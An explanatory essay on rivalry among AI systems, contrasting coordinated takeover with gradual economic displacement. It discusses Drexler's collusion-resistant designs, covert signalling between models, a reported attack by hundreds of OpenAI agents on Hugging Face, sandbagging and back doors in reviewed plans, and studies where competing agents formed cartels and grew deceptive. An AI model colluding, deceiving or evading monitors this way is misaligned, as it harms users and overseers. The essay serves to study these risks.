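# Rivalry among AI systems and the displacement of humans by competition

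## Two ways people could lose their place: takeover and displacement

AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI), worry that people could lose their role in running the world. This could happen in two ways. AI systems could seize power, as in a coup. Or businesses, governments and individuals could gradually hand over work, property and decisions to AI systems, each for sensible reasons, until people control very little. Safeguards that work well against a takeover may do nothing to prevent this displacement.

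Most writing on how people could lose their place to AI has been about takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scenario as a fairly sudden loss of control, in which AI systems outmanoeuvre people or coordinate to betray them. It contrasts this with a slow loss of control that requires no coordinated power-seeking by AI.

### Coalitions, takeovers and displacement

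A multipolar world has many independent AI systems or AI-run organisations, none of them dominant. A continent's freight market would be multipolar, for example, if five unrelated AI systems each routed about a fifth of the freight and a shipper could switch from one to another in an afternoon. The opposite is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

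A multipolar world can still contain coalitions. A coalition is a group of AI systems that act together towards a shared end, whether they bargain openly or each expects the others to cooperate. Suppose one AI system pays a bank's invoices and another, from a different developer, audits the payments. If the auditor starts passing false invoices, and the payer sends part of the money to buy computing power for both of them, the two form a coalition against the bank.

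A coordinated takeover is a seizure of power that requires several AI systems to act together against people. If one system could seize power alone, the world would hardly be multipolar. For example, separate AI systems might run a country's power grid, payment network and police drones, and all three might stop taking the government's orders on the same morning. The plan depends on every member. If the payment system refuses to take part, or reports the plan the evening before, the government can still pay its soldiers and will probably survive.

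Uncoordinated displacement happens when people lose income, ownership or control because each actor separately gains by replacing them. For example, an AI system might plan lorry routes for a tenth of a dispatcher's wage. If one of forty haulage firms adopts it and cuts its prices, the other 39 might follow within two years to keep their customers. The dispatchers would lose their jobs even though no firm consulted any other and no AI system disobeyed anyone.

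A single refusal can wreck a takeover, but a haulier who keeps his dispatchers out of principle does little to slow displacement and makes his own bankruptcy more likely. Displacement can also put a future coalition of AI systems in a position to take over. AI systems can only seize a power grid if they already run it, and they may well run it because human operators cost more.

"Alignment" has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, an AI system is aligned when it does what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants. The dispatching system is aligned with the haulier in this sense, but the corrupt auditor is not aligned with the bank. Kulveit and colleagues use the word more widely, for how well any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what people want. On their usage, the haulage trade as a whole could become misaligned while all its software stayed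 obedient, so they think aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough. The narrow sense suits this dispute better because it separates the question of whether each AI system obeys its principal from the question of whether people do well in a world full of obedient AI systems.

### Three human shares

A human share is the fraction of something that people hold, and it matters a great deal what the something is.

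The human share of income from work is the part of total income that people receive as pay. Kulveit and colleagues note that it has stayed at around 60% of GDP in the United States for over a century. The human share of wealth is the part of all land, buildings, companies and other assets that people own, directly or through bodies such as pension funds. The human share of decisions is the fraction of world-shaping choices (what to build, whom to hire, which laws to pass) that people make. This last share is the hardest to measure, because it can be unclear who made a choice, as when a person clicks on a product that an algorithm recommended.

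One share can collapse while another does not move. Take a country with 100 units of income a year, 60 of them wages and 40 profits, where people own every firm. AI triples the total to 300, and wages drop to 30. The human share of income from work has gone from 60% to 10%. The human share of wealth is still 100%, and people as a group now receive 300 units where they used to receive 100. (As a group: a dispatcher who owned no shares has lost her wage and gained nothing. How people divide their holdings among themselves is a separate problem, and a serious one.)

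Now suppose that the owners let AI systems manage the firms, since the systems pick better investments, and that after a few years the owners stop reading the reports. The firms have become AI-run holdings, meaning assets that AI systems manage and reinvest without effective human direction, whoever holds the legal title. The human share of wealth is still 100% on paper, but humans make almost none of the decisions about it. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a similar path, in which labour's share of GDP tends towards zero while people live on capital income, state redistribution or a universal basic income, and their part in economic decisions shrinks. They add that some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves, and then the human share of wealth would fall too.

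The shares can also differ in the other direction. A town where AI-run companies own most of the buildings can still have a human council that sets the property tax and decides what gets built.

### Relative and absolute loss

People suffer a relative loss when their share of the total shrinks, and an absolute loss when they have less than before. The workers in the example suffered both, since their share of income fell to a tenth and their pay fell from 60 units to 30. If AI had instead raised total income tenfold, to 1,000, and wages had still been a tenth of it, workers would have earned 100. Their share would have fallen just as far, but their pay would have risen by two thirds.

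An absolute loss depends on what people can buy, so units of money can mislead here. Kulveit and colleagues use the term absolute disempowerment for an outcome in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making even necessities hard to afford while the economy as a whole produces more. They warn that this might happen. A worker could then be colder and hungrier on 100 units than she was on 60. In what they call relative disempowerment, people have considerable wealth but less and less influence on the economy. They count this as an enormous loss even if living standards never drop, because people could no longer direct resources to the ends they choose. Not everyone will agree that a smaller share of a much larger economy is a loss.

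### How much rivalry already exists

The AI industry is already multipolar. The clearest evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Their median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and none lasted a hundred days.

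Of the 17 record-setting models that followed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's later table, nine took first place from another company's model, and the other eight were OpenAI models that replaced OpenAI models. Companies therefore hold the lead much longer than individual models do. OpenAI, for example, led without a break from April to November 2025. All the record holders came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

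In a newer count, Globaia, which charts AI progress from Epoch AI's data, finds that the record had passed from one company to another 12 times by November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then led with 174 points, compared with 122 for GPT-4.

These counts are less reliable than they look, because Epoch AI treats any higher score as a change of leader and recalculates old scores as new tests come in. Its earlier figures put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.0 to 161.3, while the later table has Fable 5 ahead, at 162.5 to 161.7. Both gaps are far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The choice of test also matters. In an earlier comparison reported in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. In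 November 2026 Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own set of 206 professional tasks. So it is hard to say who leads on a given day, which is a sign of how crowded the top is.

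A wider field of developers follows the three leaders. Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average and never by more than 14. It also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to the tests more aggressively. Even so, capabilities that only the leaders have today will probably be available to many others within a year or so.

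That could change. Globaia reports that METR, an independent evaluator, judged in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-specified tasks, and guessed that about 80% of the speedup came from AI itself. A company that compounds such gains faster than its rivals might gain a permanent lead. But the estimate is subjective and covers a single company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The leading models also can't yet take over an ordinary office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

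None of this shows that the AI systems themselves have opposed goals, even when their makers compete for customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Two rival companies may train their systems on similar text by similar methods and end up with systems that have similar goals, including goals that neither company intended. Copies of one model can also pursue opposed goals, as when they work for both sides in a lawsuit. According to Globaia, around 30,000 agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. Whether they amount to 30,000 parties or one depends on what each of them pursues, which test scores do not measure.

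We can learn more about displacement from the rivalry between companies. Competing developers cut prices. PYMNTS reports that in November 2026 Meta released a model for repetitive agent tasks at ten cents per million input tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. A haulier deciding whether to keep his dispatchers cares about what the models cost, not whether they have opposed goals.

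### The question and the main views

Does a safeguard against coordinated takeover do anything against uncoordinated displacement, and if not, what would?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes that people rely on AI systems' differing goals and mutual checks for safety. Kulveit and colleagues answer with gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people could lose their influence step by step even if AI systems never conspire. A more hopeful view is that people who own assets and have loyal AI agents will keep their share of wealth because their agents can invest and bargain as well as anyone else's. Some would add that a falling share matters little as long as people have more than before. Those who think people need further protection suggest collective human ownership, taxes on automation, or entitlements that holders cannot sell, but they disagree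 about whether any of these could last without a central power to enforce it.

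## The case for safety through rivalry among AI systems

Drexler's strategy of safety through rivalry appeals to people who doubt that anyone will soon build a very capable AI system that deserves complete trust. A bank can't be sure that its cashier and its auditor are honest, but it can hire them separately and pay the auditor to find the cashier's thefts. Drexler thinks people can treat AI systems far cleverer than any auditor in much the same way. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

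### How to make collusion fail

AI systems collude when they secretly cooperate against the people who use them. If highly capable systems always colluded, having one check another would add no safety. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that they would not always collude. He discusses oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, and allows that each might be smarter than any person and willing to lie. He argues that whether they could get away with lying together depends on their circumstances, which designers control. He listed five relevant conditions in 2019 and added communication as a sixth in his 2025 version.

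| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | A design that makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| few systems have to agree | many systems have to agree | several systems compete to propose answers |
| the plot survives some refusals | one refusal ruins the plot | several critics check each answer, and any of them can expose a false one |
| the systems have similar histories and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict | critics score points when proposers fail |
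| every system can message every other | messages pass through a few narrow channels | each component connects only to those it needs |
| the systems meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | each system acts once and sees little | a fixed model answers every question afresh, with no memory |
| all of them know all of this | they lack that knowledge | training gives each system only what its task requires |

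The effect of adding systems depends on how many of them a plot needs. If each system would join a plot with probability one in five, independently of the rest, the chance that five systems would all join is 1 in 3,125. With twenty systems and a plot that needs all twenty, it is about 1 in 95 trillion. But if any five of the twenty are enough, the chance of finding five willing systems is about 37%, so the extra systems make people less safe by giving a plotter more potential partners. The plotters would still have to find one another without approaching a system that reports them. Even so, large numbers help reliably only when each system can spoil the plot alone, which is why Drexler wants critics that can.

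Variety matters because the calculation depends on the systems deciding independently. Twenty copies of one model will probably all be willing or all unwilling, so the chance goes back to one in five however many copies people add. Memory matters because systems that meet repeatedly can threaten to punish a traitor later, but a system that forgets each encounter can't carry out that threat.

Suppose a government asks three AI systems from different developers for plans to protect its power grid from sabotage, and one system hides a back door in its plan. Five other systems review the plans, and a reviewer scores a point only when it finds a flaw that human engineers can confirm. The reviewers can't message the planners or one another, and they don't know which system wrote which plan. If all five notice the back door, it stays secret only if each one guesses that the others will keep quiet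 and gives up a point to help a system it has never dealt with.

The example relies on engineers being able to confirm a flaw once a reviewer points to it. Confirming a flaw, such as an error in a long calculation, is usually much easier than finding it. But if the engineers can't follow the explanation, reviewers can be rewarded for inventing flaws, and people must again guess which machine to believe.

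In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler extends the approach to whole projects. Generative models compete to propose and criticise plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from other competing systems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while separate systems monitor the work and report to people. He points out that large human organisations already work roughly like this, and that the arrangement contains no single superintelligent being with plans of its own. He considers alignment research extraordinarily important, partly because better-aligned systems are more useful, but he denies that people need a breakthrough in it before they can use advanced AI safely.

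Drexler also expects practical pressures to favour these designs, since competing proposals improve quality, critics catch mistakes and fixed models give stable results. He is probably right, but other pressures work against these designs. Customers like agents that remember earlier work and can access the whole internet. Developers train the leading models on much of the same text, so the models share a great deal of knowledge about the world and probably about each other. Running twenty copies of one good model is also more convenient than finding twenty unrelated ones. Drexler's conditions won't arise by default, though a careful designer can arrange them.

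### Checks and balances in the wider world

Drexler's designs suit an organisation that controls all the AI systems involved. Nobody controls all the AI systems in the world, so other defenders of rivalry look to institutions. The nonprofit Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* treats civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists. No one could feed a city or design a computer chip alone, but millions of specialists do these things by making requests of one another, mostly voluntarily. The institute would rather admit AI systems to this arrangement as new players than try to build one with perfect values and put it in charge.

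The argument takes the United States Constitution as its model. The framers assumed that officials would often have bad motives, so they gave each office limited powers and set the offices against one another, accepting slower government to lower the risk of tyranny. AI systems could restrain one another in the same way. A system that is small compared with everyone else gains more from hiring and trading with others than from fighting them, so it has reason to uphold the rules. Foresight Institute adds that even AI systems better than people at everything might trade with them, because each side can still gain by specialising in what it does comparatively well.

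The incentive fails if one system becomes nearly as large as the rest of the world. Foresight Institute thinks even the prospect of such a system is dangerous. A nuclear-armed government that expects a rival's AI to conquer the world has a reason to attack first, even if it is mistaken. A world of many moderately powerful systems gives governments less reason to panic. This argument for rivalry doesn't depend on how well AI systems would check one another.

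The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion in *Gradual Empowerment?*, his February 2025 Marginal Revolution post responding to Kulveit and colleagues. He notes that people were already cloning DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, for tiny sums, and he expects a fairly decentralised future with "lots of checks and balances, and plenty of human ownership to boot". The steady spread of open-weight models since then fits his expectation of decentralisation, but it is weaker evidence about who will own the assets.

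Cowen's main argument is that anyone would be helpless if the rest of society lined up against them, yet this almost never happens to people who aren't extreme criminals, because the rest of society doesn't collude well enough to exploit them. He expects AI systems to be no better at colluding, and thinks Chinese and American systems are especially unlikely to join forces. The comparison may be too comforting, because people want rules that protect a lone person partly since they could end up in the same position, whereas an AI system will never become a human. Cowen also doesn't model how likely worldwide collusion is, though he predicts, perhaps rightly, that a serious model would support him. And Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that AI systems will collude, so his argument counts more heavily against an AI takeover than against their thesis.

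### Why rivals might cooperate anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, made the standard objection to Drexler. He argued that if twenty systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, it is hubris to think that people can arrange for them to betray one another. The systems don't need a common goal to cooperate, as long as each prefers a share of the winnings to nothing.

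In game theory, the players' payoffs in a constant-sum game always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what the other loses. In a non-constant-sum game the total varies, and both players can gain, as when a farmer sells grain to a miller.

Suppose AI system A's goal is to fill the world with as many bridges as possible. If system B's goal is to have as few bridges as possible, their game is constant-sum. If B's goal is to build telescopes and it is indifferent to bridges, the game is not constant-sum, because the two systems could overpower people together and then toss a coin for control of everything. Each pair of numbers in the table gives A's payoff, then B's. The few bridges and telescopes that people build when left in charge count as zero.

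| Outcome | Opposite goals (bridges against no bridges) | Different goals (bridges and telescopes) |
|---|---|---|
| A controls everything | 1, −1 (total 0) | 1, 0 (total 1) |
| B controls everything | −1, 1 (total 0) | 0, 1 (total 1) |
| People stay in control | 0, 0 (total 0) | 0, 0 (total 0) |
| Joint takeover, then a coin toss (average) | 0, 0 (total 0) | ½, ½ (total 1) |

If the two systems have exactly opposite goals, the coin toss is worth no more to either than leaving people in charge, so a small risk or loss is enough to deter both. If their goals merely differ, the toss is worth ½ to each. A system that wants to build bridges and one that wants to build telescopes would therefore still do better by taking over together than by leaving people in charge, even though their goals have nothing in common.

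Almost any two goals that a developer might produce by accident are different rather than opposite. A developer can train one system on the negative of another's score, but a system's eventual goals may not match its score, and Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods give developers anything like the control needed to make goals opposite. So Drexler can't rest his case on perfectly opposed goals, and he mostly relies instead on conditions that lower the odds that a plot succeeds.

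Suppose people let obedient systems use some resources for their own ends, worth 0.1 to each system, and shut down any system they catch plotting. A joint takeover is now worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. If people also promise 0.3 to any system that exposes a plot, reporting is the better choice unless the plot's chance of success is above 60%. The reward has to be credible, though, because a system that expects people to shut it down after it reports has no reason to report. People can also join coalitions, and AI systems with unrelated goals have no obvious reason to prefer allying with one another to allying with us.

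Yudkowsky replies that AI systems could make better deals with each other than with us. He thinks very intelligent systems could simulate one another's reasoning and cooperate with those they expect to cooperate in return. People can't predict AI systems well enough to take part in such a deal. If they could, they wouldn't need rival systems to check one another, because they could bargain with a single system they understood.

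Foresight Institute favours a world of many AI systems, but it provides some support for this worry. It cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that programs able to read each other's source code may cooperate where we would normally expect betrayal. It also describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had bad insider news about Microsoft. The system was told not to reveal the news but was allowed to discuss the weather. When a user asked for investment advice, it wrote about clouds on the horizon, and a second AI system worked out the bad news from that remark. Removing direct channels between systems may therefore not stop them from passing information secretly if one of them reads what another writes.

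Drexler thinks his opponents haven't yet made an explicit argument for robust collusion, and he quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the case for it "makes a lot of implicit assumptions". Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AI systems resist collusion, so describing one that fails doesn't refute him. This logic is sound, but it doesn't help much in practice, because governments and companies need to know which arrangements work, and people can't yet test any of them on systems much smarter than themselves.

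Drexler also considers a worst case in which isolated systems are so intelligent that each deduces the existence of others like itself and decides to cooperate with them unseen. He replies that such systems would also deduce the existence of systems unlike themselves, including competitors and judges tasked with catching them, and would conclude that collusion was too risky. This argument depends on the judges being different, because the same deduction could lead judges that reason like the colluding systems to join them. Drexler recommends more suspicion toward copies of a single model. He says people should count them as one source of information, however many there are, and could re-run them from saved states in altered circumstances to catch inconsistent behaviour.

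Yudkowsky accepts that developers might get relatively weak AI systems not to cooperate with one another, but asks how anyone could use them to protect the world from stronger systems that might arrive six months later. Drexler would use them for engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attacks, so that people could build strong physical defences before stronger systems arrived. Whatever those systems then planned would have little effect. There may not be enough time, because defences on that scale could take much longer to build than the year or so that other developers will probably need to match today's leaders, unless AI speeds up construction as much as design.

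Drexler seems right that collusion is avoidable, at least when careful designers build systems not much smarter than their overseers. Yudkowsky's objection gets stronger as systems become better at predicting one another. It is strongest for systems that already run much of the world, because nobody can choose what those systems remember or whom they communicate with.

### The agents that did act together

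Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their report for METR, that hundreds of AI agents under test at OpenAI acted together in July 2026 to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack is a reason to doubt that separate agents will automatically keep one another honest.

The agents weren't rivals, however. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) attributes most of the activity to one internal OpenAI model and roughly 5% to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the participants were nearly copies of one another. Their circumstances also resembled the conditions that Drexler says make collusion easy. The agents had similar histories, they could communicate although they ran in separate sandboxes, and the attack didn't need all of them. About 1,200 agents were using the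 shared message board, and some 500 of them neither joined the attack nor stopped it.

The incident is good evidence that similar agents can collude at scale when they can communicate, and that isolating them is harder than it sounds, but it is weak evidence about models from different developers with conflicting tasks. A fairer test of safety through rivalry would put such models in the same situation and reward some of them for reporting the others.

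### Which harms a defector can prevent

If safety through rivalry works, it protects people against harms that require a joint plan, which a single defector could expose or spoil. The most serious of these is a coordinated takeover. In other cases, a planner and its reviewers might pass off a sabotaged design, several models might hide a dangerous ability during safety tests, or AI systems that do research might falsify results about how to control their successors. Each plan depends on secrecy, so a single report to someone who can act in time may be enough to stop it.

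Drexler also wants strong physical defences, partly because a warning is of little use against a plan that takes minutes to carry out, and partly because rivalry between AI systems does nothing to stop a malicious person whose own AI system obeys him. Rivalry doesn't prevent uncoordinated displacement either, since there is no plot to expose.

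## The case that competition displaces people without any coalition

Rivalry can prevent a takeover because one AI system's refusal to take part may be enough to stop the plan. Displacement continues even when some firms refuse to replace their staff, because their customers can buy from firms that have replaced theirs.

Suppose twenty firms compete, and each would replace its workers with probability one in five, independently of the rest. Displacement can start with one willing firm, and the chance that at least one of the twenty is willing is about 99%, compared with 67% if there were only five firms. If a plot instead needed twenty AI systems, each willing with the same independent probability, the chance that all of them would be willing is about 1 in 95 trillion. Adding competitors therefore makes displacement more likely and a plot that needs all of them less likely.

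For competition to displace people in this way, a firm willing to replace them must be able to grow until it can serve everyone, and customers must care more about price than about who does the work. A village barber with devoted clients might stay in business for decades, but a haulier who works for supermarkets probably can't resist automation for long, because the supermarkets have rivals too.

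### Who gains when an AI system takes the job

Suppose a buyer values a task at 100. A person needs at least 40 to do it, because she has to cover her rent and food, and an AI system does it for 5.

| Arrangement | Price | Buyer's gain | AI sellers' profit | Person's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person does the task | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| AI sellers form a cartel | just under 40 | just over 60 | just under 35 | 0 |
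| AI sellers compete | about 5 | about 95 | about 0 | 0 |

A cartel charges just under 40 because at any higher price the buyer would hire the person. Competing sellers undercut one another until the price is close to 5. Rivalry moves about 35 from the sellers to the buyer, but the person loses the job either way.

Whether people benefit depends on what they have. People with money to spend gain from a price of 5. The sellers' owners do better under the cartel, and if the person owned all of it, its profit would nearly replace her lost pay. If she has neither savings nor shares, she gains nothing from cheap services because she can't afford them. If the buyer is an AI-run holding, there may be no person on either side of the sale.

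Foresight Institute points out that people could still trade with AI systems better than them at everything, but that doesn't protect her pay. She will probably be worth hiring at some price, but that price may be too low to live on. Nobody will offer her more than about 5 as long as sellers can supply all the AI work that buyers want. If computing power were so scarce that AI systems could earn more than 40 elsewhere in the same time, she would keep the job, so the outcome depends a good deal on how fast companies can build more computing power.

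In simulations, AI sellers tend to let prices fall to unprofitable levels. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a year in which AI models ran five firms that sold the same good, and customers bought from the cheapest firm they could see. The firms failed to keep prices profitable on their own, though some models were more prone to price crashes than others.

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied a similar contest, typically between four AI agents that each ran a vending-machine business at the same location. Across twelve models, the average profit was $1,447 against rivals and $3,076 alone, although some of the difference must come from sharing customers. Some agents tried to form a cartel. One running on Claude Opus 4.6 emailed a competitor running on Gemini 3 Pro to suggest that both charge $2.50 for standard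 items and $3.00 for water.

### Why firms would hand over more and more

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose nearly all their tasks in this way, and with them their influence over the economy. In their account, the economy serves people without anyone ordering it to, because firms pay people to work and people spend their pay on what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP in the United States. Coffee, for example, reaches the shops because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because their customers have earned some.

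Earlier machines left this circle intact. Looms took over weaving and calculators took over arithmetic, but people moved to work that the machines couldn't do, such as deciding which sums were worth doing. Drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could take over these decisions too. They describe four pressures on firms to let it do so.

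The most direct pressure on firms to give up human oversight comes from competitors. A haulier whose manager approves every quote might answer a customer within the hour, while a rival whose AI system sets prices without approval answers in a second. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same to happen when firms choose investments and suppliers, so that firms with strict human oversight fall behind those that give it up.

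AI systems are also easy to copy. A good dispatcher takes years to train, and a firm that wants ten more has to find them, but a firm with a good dispatching system can run ten thousand copies day and night for the cost of the computing power. This could let one willing firm grow to serve a whole market, and it gives investors a reason to prefer firms that don't depend on people.

Regulation and taxes add to the pressure by raising the cost of human work but not of AI work. Employers have to pay minimum wages, meet safety standards and contribute to social security, and governments tax wages. If 10 of the 40 that the person in the example needs goes to the state, she needs only 30 herself, but an AI system that costs 35 would still replace her. The European Union and China both have binding rules on AI, so Kulveit and colleagues exaggerated when they wrote in 2025 that AI operated in a regulatory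 vacuum. But those rules mainly govern what AI systems may do, so the difference in labour costs remains.

The last pressure acts before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to keep the accounts in ten years has less reason to train as an accountant, and firms have less reason to train her. Ten years later there are fewer good accountants, so firms need AI even if it has turned out worse than everyone expected. A country that then decided to rely on human accountants again might struggle to find people to teach new ones.

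As pay falls, people can buy less, and firms have less reason to produce for them. Because dismissed workers are also customers, competing firms may even automate more than is good for the firms themselves. People also lose some of their deliberate influence. A strike doesn't threaten a firm that can run without the strikers, and a boycott hardly matters to a firm that sells mainly to other automated firms. Governments could step in, but Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to spend part of their growing wealth on influencing them, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would need its citizens less.

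The argument holds only if AI systems can replace people in almost every kind of work, because people would still earn some pay from any important task that needed them. Today's leading models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an ordinary employee, so that condition isn't met yet. Rising wages in the meantime wouldn't refute the thesis, because in a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. This makes their thesis hard to test early on, which is both a weakness and a reason for worry.

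Kulveit and colleagues make a parallel argument about culture, including beliefs and customs as well as art. Songs, recipes and ideologies compete to spread, some by helping the people who adopt them and others by exploiting them. All of them have needed people to carry them, so a creed that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can write, recommend and consume culture themselves. An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm. They worry more about AI systems that rapidly test variants of a message to find the most gripping one,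 and about artificial companions more patient than any friend. People may take these up gladly before they learn to recognise the dangers, and anyone who abstains may lose touch with everyone who doesn't.

### Processes that nobody has to intend

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed calling this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter which agents carry it out. If kinder people took over every haulage firm in the country, the pressure to replace dispatchers would be just as strong. Critch imagined automated companies in materials, construction and utilities that trade mostly with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. They keep producing while using up the farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen that people need. In 2004 Nick Bostrom had raised a related worry about unregulated competition.

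Critch's example of company boards is easier to believe. A board appoints an automated chief executive that does what the board wants, and the two meet regularly so that the board can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, and rivals that skip them win business. So the board tells the chief executive to carry on without meetings, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely.

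Suppose that two rival boards each value their situation at 10 if both keep the meetings and at 8 if both drop them. If only one drops them, it wins customers and values its situation at 12, while the other values its own at 5. Each board is better off dropping the meetings whether the other keeps them (12 rather than 10) or drops them (8 rather than 5), so both drop them and end up at 8. Both would sign an agreement to keep the meetings, but Critch suggests that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may prevent this.

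Some people would call the chief executive well aligned throughout, since it obeys every instruction. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding "almost aligned" up to "aligned". Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, while 1 stays 1. The comparison assumes that small errors build up, which happens only if nobody corrects them. Here, errors were corrected in the meetings, and competition removed the meetings.

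Selection can have similar effects without any such decision. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), one group of AI agents drifted towards using fewer tokens and giving less accurate answers, although the experimenters gave them no feedback and never told them how the market paid. Presumably the agents that cut corners did better than the others, whether or not they did so deliberately.

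### What competition does to AI behaviour

Competition might also make AI systems treat people worse, even if their developers tell them to behave. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. (Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from real news articles. A model wrote two versions for each item, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

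El and Zou then trained each model in two ways. One method trained it on the version that most of the audience preferred. The other, which they call text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience members had thought of both versions. They had each trained model compete with its untrained counterpart on 1,024 new items in each of the three tasks, and asked GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of its contests.

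| Task and harm | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's harmful texts, before and after | Llama's win rate | Llama's harmful texts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7%, 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
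| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6%, 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news article was at least 78. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, so the gains weren't limited to the simulated audience.

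The abstract makes the trade-off look steeper than this. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% is a margin in paired choices, which may not translate into sales, and the 14.0% is a relative rise, from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%. The abstract's election figures pair one model's gain with the other model's harms. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and schooling instead of by biography, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

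Still, something in training made most of the harms more common, and the most likely reason is that the audience can't check what it reads. A false claim about silicone can win a sale, and the buyer bears the cost. Economists call this an externality, a cost that an actor imposes on others without bearing it. El and Zou also tried to train an OpenAI model, but OpenAI's service rejected the election material on safety grounds. They found no comparable barrier to training for sales or for attention on social media.

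In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts from a simulated client that couldn't see the bidders' true abilities. After each session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Even when the original instructions didn't mention deception, all six models made deceptive claims in a larger share of their turns after a single revision. The range across models rose from between 36% and 64% to between 48% and 78%. Their win rates also rose, from at most 10% to between 20% and 48%.

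Before any revision, the agents told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions. When Ying and colleagues steered the revisions towards honesty, some agents still won, and Gemini won every time. Those winners kept deceptive turns down to about 40%, but Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session than agents without such steering. Deceptive strategies also carried over better to new kinds of contract. In nine unfamiliar settings, Qwen won all of its bids with a strategy steered towards deception and two thirds with one steered towards honesty.

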